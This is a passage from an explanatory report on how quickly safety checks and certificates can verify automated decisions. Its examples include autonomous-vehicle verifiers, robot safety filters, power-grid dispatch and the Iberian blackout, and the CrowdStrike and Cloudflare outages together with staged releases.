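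Pek and Althoff call the time until that last point the time-to-react. In the braking example, it would be the same half-second. They start the emergency trajectory as late as possible so that the car doesn't brake for dangers that never arise. The area that other cars could legally reach grows quickly with time, so a verifier that required safety over the whole planned trajectory would reject many ordinary plans.

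The check has to keep up with the planner. According to Pek and Althoff, earlier methods were too slow for planners that produce a new trajectory 20 times a second or more, which leaves at most 50 ms to check each one. They describe their own method as capable of real-time use and tested it on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands. For the 2020 work, the team's university, the Technical University of Munich, reported that the verifier did not make the car drive any worse in simulations of everyday traffic (TUM, 2020), though this is the developers' own assessment.

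The time a check takes also varies with the number of road users nearby, so a check that is fast enough on an empty road may finish too late at a busy junction. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff propose starting with a coarse model, which gives a quick and cautious answer, and refining the model if time remains. If the verifier has to stop early, it may reject a safe manoeuvre, but it still gives the car a usable answer.

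Later designs keep the emergency trajectory. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply an emergency trajectory. The safety verifier only has to test whether that trajectory overlaps any position other road users could reach in the worst case. This moves the search for an emergency trajectory into the untrusted part of the software and leaves the trusted part with a simpler comparison.

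*Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions* describes a similar checker, called the Supervisor, for autonomous race cars. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* and added a timing check. Their Supervisor runs on a separate computer from the planner. If no new trajectory arrives within a set time, it returns a negative verdict, just as it would for an unsafe trajectory.

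Moller and colleagues measured the time for each check on two processors:

| Processor | Average | Longest | Largest deviation from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive, 800 MHz | 1.10 ms | 1.20 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Desktop, 5.1 GHz | 0.17 ms | 1.53 ms | 1.36 ms |

The desktop processor was more than six times faster on average, but its slowest check took longer than the automotive processor's. That makes the automotive processor the better choice for a system that must never miss a deadline. Both slowest times are far below 100 ms, the maximum response time that Moller and colleagues cite for autonomous vehicles. The table does not include the messages between the two computers, which sometimes took longer under heavy load.

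The Supervisor also checked much less than Pek and Althoff's verifier. It tested whether the car could physically follow the trajectory, using limits on acceleration and turning, and calculated measures such as the distance from a reference path. It did not test for collisions with other road users, because the automotive processor was too limited for a full collision check. The fallback was also unfinished. A millisecond is therefore a realistic time for confirming that a car can follow a trajectory, but it is weak evidence of how long it takes to confirm that the trajectory is safe in traffic.

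### Robots that follow instructions in words

Vision-language-action (VLA) models control robots from camera images and written instructions. The same robot may stack blocks and later wipe a table, with different objects to avoid in each task. Most safety filters, which override a robot's unsafe actions, enforce a fixed rule, so engineers have to redesign or retrain them to enforce a different one.

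Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a safety filter that takes its rule as text, such as an instruction to avoid a wine bottle (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, August 2026). It draws on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating how close to failure a machine will come if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If even the safest actions lead to failure, the current state is already unsafe. For a simple machine with a known model, this calculation can support a guarantee. Their filter instead uses a neural network trained to estimate the result from images and text.

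The filter scores each action the robot's controller proposes and replaces any that score too low. The faster way to replace an action is to use the output of a second network trained to choose safe actions. The slower way is to generate 200 alternatives and, among those with acceptable scores, pick the one closest to the original.

The robots received 20 commands a second, so the filter had 50 ms to check each one. The faster method took about 43 ms, nearly all of it to convert the images and text into a form the scoring network could use. The slower method took about 220 ms, more than four times the limit. Tabbara and colleagues used the slower method in their main experiments, where the simulator waited for the filter to finish. A physical robot could not wait, because objects around it would keep moving.

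Switching to the faster method reduced performance only slightly on most of the tasks. But on one task, stacking three blocks in a given order from camera images, the success rate fell from 52% to 33%.

Even without a deadline, the protection was partial. The table shows results for the slower method, using camera images, on two tasks in which the robot had to avoid certain objects. For the wiping task, success is the share of dirt removed.

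| Task | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The controllers in these tests were simple scripts that did not account for the obstacles, so a VLA model might collide less often even without the filter. The filter's scores are estimates from a trained network, and Tabbara and colleagues state that it does not guarantee that the robot will follow the rule. A gatekeeper could use such a filter as an extra precaution but not treat its approval as a certificate.

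Mehmood and colleagues' reachability check took 2 ms and covered every state their seven robots could reach in the model. The faster of Tabbara and colleagues' methods took over 20 times as long and gave only an estimate. The hardware differed, but the main reason is probably that Mehmood's check received positions and speeds as numbers, while Tabbara's filter had to work from images. A formal check on a robot with cameras would need another component to supply those numbers, with known limits on the error.

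It would also need a definition of failure, and many household rules are hard to express as a distance. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The most accurate model overall recognised only 56% of the failures. Two models classified every image as safe.

### Checking several actions at once

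Many VLA models produce a chunk of actions at a time. The robot can carry out one chunk while the model prepares the next, so the model and any checker have until the end of the current chunk to finish. If the robot instead waited for each new chunk, it would pause between chunks but act on fresher information.

In *PhyAI*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how long several models take to produce a chunk of actions. π0.5 took about 108 ms on Jetson Thor, a computer that a robot can carry, and 29 ms on a desktop graphics card. Cosmos3, which predicts future video along with the actions, took 1.18 seconds on eight data-centre processors. Wang and colleagues suggest that time saved by faster software could be used for a validation check.

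The next table applies the 108 ms figure to a hypothetical robot that carries out 20 actions a second. The robot takes a new image each time it starts a chunk of actions, and uses that image to prepare the next chunk. The last column shows how far a person walking at 1.5 m/s could move between the robot taking an image and starting the last action based on it.

| Actions per chunk | Time until next chunk is due | Time left for checking and other delays | Age of image at last action | Distance a person could walk |
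|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | none | – | – |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.14 s | 0.45 s | 0.7 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.95 s | 1.4 m |
| 20 | 1 s | 0.89 s | 1.95 s | 2.9 m |
| 50 | 2.5 s | 2.39 s | 4.95 s | 7.4 m |

With one action per chunk, the model misses the deadline even without a check. Ten actions per chunk would leave 220 ms for a check, but the last action would rely on an image almost a second old. With 50, the checker would have more than two seconds, but a person could cross the room before the robot responded. That delay may be acceptable in a fenced-off factory cell, but clearly not in a kitchen.

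A check that accounts for the image's age has to allow for everywhere the person could have reached since the camera took it. As with the shielded cars, this makes the robot more cautious, and it may stop when someone is merely nearby. If the check ignores the image's age, it may approve a movement into a space that someone has since entered. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the number of actions per chunk together with the delay and the robot's success at its task, since a change that gives the software more time may make the robot perform worse.

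They also recommend measuring how often a chunk arrives on time, as well as the average delay. The average is especially misleading when robots share a server. When π0.5 processed requests from 32 robots in one batch on a data-centre processor, the average was 10 ms per request, but every robot had to wait 320 ms for the batch to finish.

Tabbara and colleagues' filter could not check a whole chunk in its present form, because it scores one action from the current image, and the camera has not yet recorded the scenes in which the later actions will take place. The decision module in the black-box simplex architecture is better suited because it already checks sequences. The backup controller could add a stop to the end of each chunk, and the module could check the chunk and the stop together against a model of how nearby people and objects may move. If the module did not finish checking the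 next chunk in time, the robot would carry out the stop at the end of the current one.

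## The power grid: milliseconds for protection, minutes for dispatch

Supply and demand on a power grid must match at every moment. A shortage of power slows the generators at once, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 Hz (60 Hz in North America). Grid operators divide the work of keeping this balance into layers. The fastest layers follow simple rules that engineers set beforehand, so nobody has to recalculate the output of every power station each millisecond, which would leave a gatekeeper almost no time to check the result.

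### Six layers of decisions

Dispatch sets the output of each running power station to minimize cost. *Automatic Generation Control and its Implementation in Real Time* (Apostolopoulou, Sauer and Domínguez-García) puts the interval between dispatches at 5 to 10 minutes. Between dispatches, a central system called automatic generation control (AGC) sends small corrections to generators every 2 to 4 seconds. *Integrated Real-time Economic Dispatch and Optimal Automatic Generation Control* (Sawant, Dey and colleagues) gives similar intervals of a few seconds for AGC and five minutes or more for dispatch. These are typical values, and operators differ.

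| Layer | What it decides | Time scale | If the decision is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Whether to disconnect a line, transformer or generator | Milliseconds | A fault damages equipment or spreads |
| Primary frequency response | How far each generator changes its output when the frequency moves | Seconds | The frequency drifts until other equipment disconnects |
| AGC | How generators share a correction | 2–4 seconds | The frequency stays slightly wrong and reserves stay in use |
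| Economic dispatch | The output of each running power station | 5–10 minutes | Costs rise and some lines may approach their limits |
| Unit commitment | Which power stations run in each hour | A day ahead | A power station cannot start in time |
| Network planning | Which lines and equipment to build | Years | The grid lacks capacity when it needs it |

A protection relay compares a measurement, such as voltage or current, with a preset threshold. Primary response is nearly as simple, with each participating generator automatically raising its output in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a typical setting of 5%, a fall from 50 Hz to 49.9 Hz, which is 0.2%, makes a 500 MW generator add 4% of its capacity, or 20 MW. Both devices act too quickly for anyone to prove each action safe first, but engineers can certify the threshold or the 5% setting before installing the device.

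AGC then brings the frequency back to normal. If it needs another 60 MW from three generators with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, it signals them to add 30, 18 and 12 MW. Operators could certify the shares with each dispatch. AGC would then only have to check that each generator stays within its limits, which takes about as much arithmetic as a broker's credit check.

Proposals for AI are easiest to find at the slower layers. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge of interest in using machine learning to speed up decisions about power systems. Some researchers train neural networks to propose a dispatch directly, and others use them to give a conventional solver a better starting point. Machine learning is also common in the forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine that dispatch and unit commitment rely on. ARIA chose grid balancing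 as an early example for its programme. Planners would have months to check each new line an AI system proposed, whereas an AI system that replaced a relay would have to be certified before it began operating.

The five-minute dispatch interval is a design choice, and some engineers would like to remove it. Dispatch relies on forecasts, so AGC has to correct the forecast errors, which pushes generators away from their cheapest outputs. Sawant and colleagues combine dispatch and AGC in one controller that adjusts the outputs continuously. The controller uses conventional control engineering without AI, but it would remove the interval in which a gatekeeper could check a dispatch.

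Before the controller runs, a solver looks for a Lyapunov function to show that the grid will settle after a disturbance. In a simulated grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), the controller restored the frequency after a jump in demand. For the simulated version, the proof shows that the grid stays near its operating point after a disturbance, but not that it returns to exactly that point. The certificate also doesn't rule out generators briefly exceeding their capacity limits, which a dispatch check would normally cover.

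### What a certified dispatch would show

A certificate for a dispatch would have to show that generation matches demand plus line losses, and that every voltage and line flow stays within its limits. It would also have to show that the grid can survive the loss of any single component, such as a line, transformer or generator (the N-1 rule).

Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a city. Together they could deliver 300 MW, but the N-1 rule allows only 200 MW, because if one line fails the other two have to carry everything. The dispatch must stay within that limit even in years when no line fails.

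Finding a good dispatch is much harder than checking one. The search has to compare a huge number of output combinations, and the equations for alternating current are nonlinear, so a solver may return a solution that is not the cheapest. To check a proposal, a computer only has to solve the power-flow equations, which give the voltage at each bus and the flow on each line. If the AI system also supplies the voltages, the checker can substitute them into the equations and test whether they balance. For a grid with 793 buses, the AI system would have to supply 1,586 numbers, two for each bus.

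The choice of equations matters as much as the speed. Apostolopoulou and colleagues note that five-minute dispatch commonly uses simplified models because they are quick to solve. One of these, the DC approximation, has no variable for voltage magnitude. A certificate based on it could confirm that no line is overloaded, but not that voltages are within their limits.

### Fitting the check into five minutes

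Suppose a grid operator must consider the loss of each of 10,000 components, and solving the power-flow equations takes 10 ms per case. The N-1 check then takes 100 seconds on one processor, or about 1 second on 100 processors, because the cases are independent. Both times fit into a 300-second cycle.

The check may reject the first proposal, so the operator needs time for more than one attempt. If proposing a dispatch takes 30 seconds, the operator has time for two attempts with one processor and nine with 100 processors.

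Power-flow solvers work by repeated approximation, so some cases take longer than others, and sometimes the solver fails to reach an answer, either because no workable state exists or because the method got stuck. A gatekeeper would have to reject the action in both situations. If 3% of the cases ran until a one-second limit, the check would take 397 seconds on one processor and miss the deadline, but about 4 seconds on 100 processors.

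Stricter checks need much more computing. The next table uses the same invented grid and assumes that simulating the first moments after a failure takes five seconds for each component.

| Check | Number of cases | One processor | 100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of any one component | 10,000 | 100 seconds | 1 second |
| The same, with a simulation of the first moments | 10,000 | 13.9 hours | 8.3 minutes |
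| Loss of any two components | 49,995,000 | 5.8 days | 83 minutes |

The ordinary N-1 check compares the grid's steady states before and after a failure, but it doesn't show that the grid would get from one to the other. Voltages may swing too far on the way, and relays may disconnect more equipment before the grid settles. With 200 processors, the simulations in the second row would finish within the cycle, but they would need accurate models of every large generator and relay, which are harder to obtain than processors.

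The check also cannot correct its own inputs. If a meter reports 300 MW on a line that carries 350 MW, the check may certify a dispatch that overloads the line. Operators compare measurements to catch such errors, but they cannot do this for equipment that sends no data. Evidence that the grid can withstand the loss of one component is also little evidence that it can withstand several failures with a common cause, such as the same wrong setting in several power stations.

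### Neural networks that propose a dispatch

Giraud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the best dispatch from the demand at each bus, then tried to prove how far the predictions could exceed the grid's limits. They used four test grids with 57 to 793 buses. Their guarantees, made in advance, cover every case in which demand at each bus is between 60% and 100% of its nominal level.

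The team compared two neural network designs. The first, which they call the power network, predicts the generators' outputs and voltages, and an ordinary solver calculates the rest of the grid. This combination was 40 to 140 times faster than a full conventional calculation. The second, the voltage network, predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the line flows. It was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster.

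The difference in speed hardly matters for a five-minute dispatch. If the conventional calculation took ten seconds, the power network would need about 70 ms and the voltage network less than 0.2 ms, so either would save about ten seconds out of 300. The higher speed is useful mainly for studying thousands of possible situations.

To verify a neural network, the team's software calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output over the whole range of demand. If both bounds lie within the limits, no demand in that range can cause a violation. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the software splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. The search stops after a set time, but the best bound found by then remains valid.

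The team also used a quick version of these bounds during training to penalise networks that might perform badly somewhere in the range. The table gives results for voltage networks trained this way. Violations are measured as how far the voltage goes beyond the permitted limit, as a percentage of normal voltage.

| Grid | Time limit for verification | Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Guaranteed maximum violation |
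|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 seconds | 0% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 100 seconds | 2% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 300 seconds | 8% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 300 seconds | 5% | 35% |

On the largest grid, the true worst case is between 5% and 35%. On a 400 kV line, 35% would be 140 kV, far more than any operator could accept, and Giraud and colleagues agree that the bound might need to be lowered before widespread use. Without the training penalty, the bound was 53 times the normal voltage, probably more because the method is loose than because of anything the network would do. The best result was on the 57-bus grid, where the team proved that the predicted line flows would never exceed their limits.

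Another weakness of the voltage network is that its predicted voltages do not exactly match the demand it was given. On the 793-bus grid, the mismatch averaged about 15% at individual buses, so the real grid would settle into a somewhat different state from the one the certificate describes. The power network avoids this because the solver balances the grid exactly, but its guarantee covers only the generators, not the lines or the other buses.

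Neither guarantee covers the N-1 rule or limits on how fast generators can change their output. Both also assume a fixed layout of lines. If an operator switches a line in or out, the equations change and the certificate no longer applies. Training the largest voltage network took 28 hours, so an operator would need to train networks for other layouts beforehand.

A network is easier to certify for a narrower range of demand. Reducing the range cut the power networks' worst-case violations almost to zero, although the voltage networks' violations remained large. An operator can usually predict demand fairly well over the next five minutes, and could certify the network for only the expected range. But verification would take 100 to 300 seconds, which is between a third and all of the five-minute dispatch cycle.

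It seems simpler to generate a dispatch with the neural network and then run the N-1 check on it. Generating the dispatch takes milliseconds, the check takes seconds on enough processors, and nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. The research by Giraud and colleagues would still help, because fewer dispatches would fail the check if the neural network made fewer bad predictions.

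### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. It was the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate.

It was also the first on that grid to result from a cascade of excessive voltages. Alternating current involves reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and the voltage rises unless generators or coils called shunt reactors absorb it. If a power station absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further, and other power stations may disconnect to avoid damage.

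The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from ENTSO-E's slides on the panel's earlier findings, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

| Time | Event | Seconds after the first loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in the Granada area disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | 0 |
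| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France | 27 |

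The whole sequence took 27 seconds, less than a tenth of a five-minute dispatch cycle. AGC could have sent about seven corrections in that time, but it adjusts generators' active power, not voltage. According to the panel's incident classification, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. European rules count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds.

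Half an hour earlier, operators still had time to act. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, describes an oscillation that began at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes, with voltages swinging by up to 30 kV in the worst-affected places. Others followed at 12:16 and 12:19. The operator connected more lines and cut exports. This damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.

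After 12:22, Red Eléctrica decided to start another gas-fired power station in the south to help control the voltage. The station needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed first. But this decision belonged to the unit-commitment layer, and the operator had had much more time to make it there. The evening before, a power station in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule for the 28th. The operator replaced it overnight, but concluded after security assessments in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. The operator could have checked that decision more slowly and thoroughly, though it is unclear whether this would have changed the answer.

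Operators also had shunt reactors left to connect. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors when the oscillations lowered the voltage. They switched the reactors by hand, and the voltage rose too fast for them to connect the rest.

The regional coordination centres' usual N-1 analysis found no violations during operational planning, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Red Eléctrica says the events went far beyond the N-1 rule. That is true of the total loss, but the Granada transformer was a single component, and the next large losses came 19 seconds later as the voltage rose. A check that modelled the relays and the generators' real behaviour might have shown that one loss could lead to others.

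Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that the company's daily calculations always assumed that power stations followed the voltage rules, and that on 28 April the conventional ones absorbed less reactive power than required. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators. The panel, which was not asked to assign responsibility, found that some conventional generators had diverged from the requirements, but it also listed the hand-switched reactors and the rules for renewable plants among the causes. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they reduced their output they also absorbed less.

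Measurements were incomplete too. At about 12:22, Red Eléctrica noticed an unexplained 845 MW increase in demand on its network. It attributed nearly 700 MW of this to lost output from installations smaller than 1 MW, including rooftop solar panels, which it could not observe. A certificate calculated at that moment would have had to rely on a guess about what those installations would do next.

Spain's limit of 435 kV on the 400 kV network left little room for any of these errors, because it was only 5 kV below 440 kV, which is 10% above normal. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. At 12:30 the voltages were still within the permitted range, so a gatekeeper applying the official limits would have had no reason to object.

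By 12:32:57, only automatic equipment could have responded in time, and its behaviour depended on settings engineers had chosen long before. The panel found that many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Red Eléctrica says that some plants disconnected while the voltage was still within the range they had to tolerate. The transformer at Granada disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. Engineers rarely change such settings, so a checker could spend days confirming that each relay waits long enough before acting and that one relay's action does not worsen conditions for the others.

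Fallbacks need the same advance work. In Spain and Portugal, the systems that automatically disconnect customers when the frequency falls activated as planned. They could not stop the collapse, because disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of power but also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel recommends updating these systems to handle fast voltage changes and having generators control voltage dynamically. It considers its solutions already technically feasible.

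### Holding the last dispatch

If no certificate arrives before the next dispatch is due, the simplest fallback is to keep the previous dispatch in place. Power stations keep their existing output targets, and automatic generation control (AGC) makes up the difference as demand changes. If this lasts only a cycle or two while grid conditions are stable, the main effect is probably slightly higher fuel costs.

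How long this works depends on how fast demand is changing and how much reserve AGC has. If AGC can add 300 MW and demand rises by 20 MW a minute, the reserve lasts 15 minutes, or three missed cycles. In the early evening, when people come home as solar output falls, the shortfall might grow by 60 MW a minute. The reserve would then last only five minutes, and a second missed certificate would be dangerous.

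Even with enough total reserve, a dispatch certified for one pattern of demand may overload a line when demand shifts from one city to another. Wind and solar plants also can't always hold their last output, because the weather may change before the next certificate arrives.

Holding the old dispatch is most dangerous just after a component fails. In the example of three lines supplying a city with 200 MW, losing one line leaves the other two carrying 100 MW each, which is their limit. If another fails, the last line has to carry all 200 MW. The operator therefore needs a new dispatch quickly, perhaps one that starts a generator inside the city and cuts the total flow on the lines to 100 MW. If the gatekeeper keeps the old dispatch because the new one has no certificate, the city remains one failure away from a blackout.

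The operator could prepare for this by certifying replacement dispatches before anything fails, much as the black-box simplex architecture stores a safe sequence of commands. Using the earlier figure of 100 seconds of processor time per N-1 check, checking replacements for the 50 most dangerous failures would take about 50 seconds on 100 processors. That fits into a five-minute cycle, although finding the 50 replacements would take more time. Each certificate could also cover 15 minutes of forecast demand, so that one late check would not leave the operator without a valid dispatch.

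Even a well-prepared fallback can be wrong for the problem. Part of the voltage rise in Spain came from schedule changes, as solar plants reduced their output and absorbed less reactive power. Holding the earlier schedule might have avoided some of that rise. But Red Eléctrica had cut exports to damp the oscillations, and leaving exports unchanged could have let the oscillations grow.

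## Cloud and network changes: waiting is possible but often skipped

Engineers who run cloud services and computer networks can usually choose when to act, whereas a grid operator has to issue a new dispatch every few minutes because demand keeps changing. An infrastructure change alters the settings or resources that running software depends on. It may give an employee access to stored files, reroute traffic, delete a database, or push a new configuration file to thousands of machines.

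While a change waits, the existing setup usually keeps working. The employee gets the files an hour later, and the unwanted database costs a little more to keep for another day. If no certificate arrives, the gatekeeper can leave the setup as it is. A few changes are urgent, such as cancelling a stolen password, blocking an attack or repairing an outage. But operators also rush changes that could wait, as three large outages in 2024 and 2025 showed.

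### Proving who has access

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets customers write policies that set who may do what with which resource. Policies can contain many rules, exceptions and wildcards, so people misjudge what they allow. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an Amazon tool that answers questions about every possible request at once.

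Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. To check whether outsiders can read certain files, it adds the condition that the request is an outsider's request to read them. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for such a request. If the solver proves that none exists, the policy does not allow any outsider to read the files.

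The same method can compare two versions of a policy. Suppose the old version lets anyone read files whose names begin with "public", and an engineer shortens the prefix to "pub". The solver looks for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses, and might return an outsider's request to read "publisher-contracts". A test on a sample of file names could easily miss this request.

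Some policies could in theory take the solver impractically long to check, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and no known method is always fast for problems in that class. Amazon can still run such checks while a customer waits. Its storage service has a setting that immediately rejects any new policy that would make files public. Neha Rungta of Amazon titled a 2022 paper *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, a rate of about 11,600 queries a second.

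Anyone can confirm that a request breaks the rule by running the policy on it. It is harder to confirm a solver's result that no such request exists. Unless the solver also produces a proof, the customer has to trust the solver itself, which is much larger than the few hundred lines of code that Dalrymple and colleagues want for a checker.

### Proving where traffic can go

A network switch forwards each packet according to a table of rules about destination addresses. One wrong rule can send packets in a loop or drop them. The older internet addressing system has about 4.3 billion addresses, too many to test one by one, so verification tools group the addresses that every switch treats alike. If the only rules are one for addresses beginning with 10 and a more specific one for those beginning with 10.1, there are three groups: addresses beginning with 10.1, other addresses beginning with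 10, and everything else. For each group, the tool traces the path packets would take through the network and checks that they would arrive where they should.

When a rule changes, only the groups of packets it affects need another check. In *VeriFlow* (2013), Khurshid, Zou and colleagues reported that a prototype did this within hundreds of microseconds per rule. Checking a whole network takes longer. *Libra* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that divides the work among many computers. It analysed a network of 10,000 switches in less than a minute.

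*Validating Datacenters at Scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019) explains a different method, which Microsoft uses in its Azure data centres. Software works out what each switch should do from the data centre's design, then checks each switch separately against its own part of that design. If all of them pass, traffic reaches its destination across the whole network. Microsoft runs such checks before making changes and also uses them to monitor the live network.

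Most network changes can wait much longer than a minute, but these tools prove only where packets go. A route is still correct if it leads to a server whose software has crashed, and software failed in all three outages.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update brought down more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack, a technology news site. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were unaffected, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows installations to be online again.

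CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which tell the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats. The faulty update consisted of detection rules meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike mentions no attack in progress that would have made an hour's delay harmful.

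The update did pass an automatic check before release. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the check missed the fault. The definition of this type of rule listed 21 pieces of information about an event, and the validator, the software that checked the rules, treated all 21 as available. The program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read an entry that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

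A formal proof based on the same definition would have been wrong in the same way, because its world model would not have matched the real program. Loading the new rules on one test computer and triggering the relevant kind of event would have exposed the fault, probably within minutes. CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule in March and then released four sets without trouble, so it relied on the validator for the next ones.

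Afterwards CrowdStrike made its build software compare the two counts and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every new set of rules and releases them in stages, waiting after each stage to look for crashes. Customers can choose when and where they receive the rules.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or an automated program (a bot). The model needs a file listing the traits, called features, that it uses to make each estimate. According to Cloudflare's (2025) outage report, a database query generated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its entire network.

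At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed some database permissions. The query began returning duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200, the most the servers had reserved memory for. Websites began showing errors at 11:28, and most did not recover until 14:30.

The servers did check the file against the limit, but the newer version of their software had no fallback for a file that was too large. It stopped serving the affected traffic when it could have kept using the previous file. The older version kept serving traffic but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked real people.

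Cloudflare wanted fast updates because bot operators change their methods quickly. Yet engineers ended the outage by installing an earlier version of the file, and Cloudflare later said that using default settings would, at worst, have lost some of the model's fine-tuning. Cloudflare could clearly have delayed the file long enough for a program to count its entries, which takes about as long as a broker's check on the size of an order.

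Engineers were changing the permissions on one part of the database at a time, but this did not limit the damage. Whenever the query ran on an updated part, the faulty file went to every server. For a while good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff first suspected an attack.

A proof about access would probably not have prevented this outage. The users could already reach the underlying tables indirectly, and the engineers only made that access explicit. A gatekeeper that checked whether anyone could now read data they should not see might reasonably have approved the change. The damage came from a query written on the assumption that its results would not include those tables.

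### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's filter had to examine larger requests, so engineers began raising the amount of each request that servers held in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB. They released this change gradually.

During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. On older servers with certain rules, turning the tool off triggered an error that had been in the code for years. Requests failed for 25 minutes for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

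Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, attributes the speed to the need to get ahead of attackers. That is a good reason to release the protection quickly, but Cloudflare released the protection gradually. The change that caused the outage only switched off a tool, and it would probably have failed on the first older server with the affected rules. Cloudflare had decided after the November outage to release settings in stages, but it had not finished the work.

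### Staged release as a slow check

In a staged release, engineers apply a change to a few machines, watch them, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. This test doesn't prove that the change is safe, but it runs on the real system, so it can expose faults that nobody thought to include in a world model.

The table shows estimates of what releasing the change in stages would have saved on 5 December, if the first stage had contained a typical mix of servers and engineers had still needed 25 minutes to find and reverse the error.

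| Share of servers in first stage | Traffic that fails | Equivalent outage of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as happened | 28% | 7 minutes |
| 10% | 2.8% | 42 seconds |
| 1% | 0.28% | 4.2 seconds |

If the change went to 1% of servers first, 28% of traffic on those servers would still fail, but engineers who watched only the network's total errors could miss the failures among ordinary ones. They would need to compare the first servers with the rest.

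Staged releases catch only faults that appear quickly. A one-hour wait in the middle of the month will miss an error that occurs only on the last day. A proof about an access policy covers requests that nobody has made yet. But a proof may rest on a wrong model, and a staged release may end too soon, so an operator with a few hours to spare has good reason to use both.

Waiting is expensive during an urgent threat, but some check is usually still worthwhile. Suppose each minute without a new protection costs customers £10,000 in successful attacks, and a faulty change would cause a £50 million outage. If 1 in 100 changes is faulty and a staged release would catch nearly all faults, waiting up to 50 minutes saves more than it costs. If only 1 in 1,000 is faulty, the limit is five minutes. On 5 December, automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change went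 out, so even a five-minute first stage might have been long enough to catch the fault.

Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". In 2026 it reported that its teams now release most internal configuration changes in stages, using a new system called Snapstone that monitors each stage and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps the old one. If there is no old file, the service either lets traffic through or blocks it, as its engineers decided beforehand. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. This is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible for faults that appeared within seconds.

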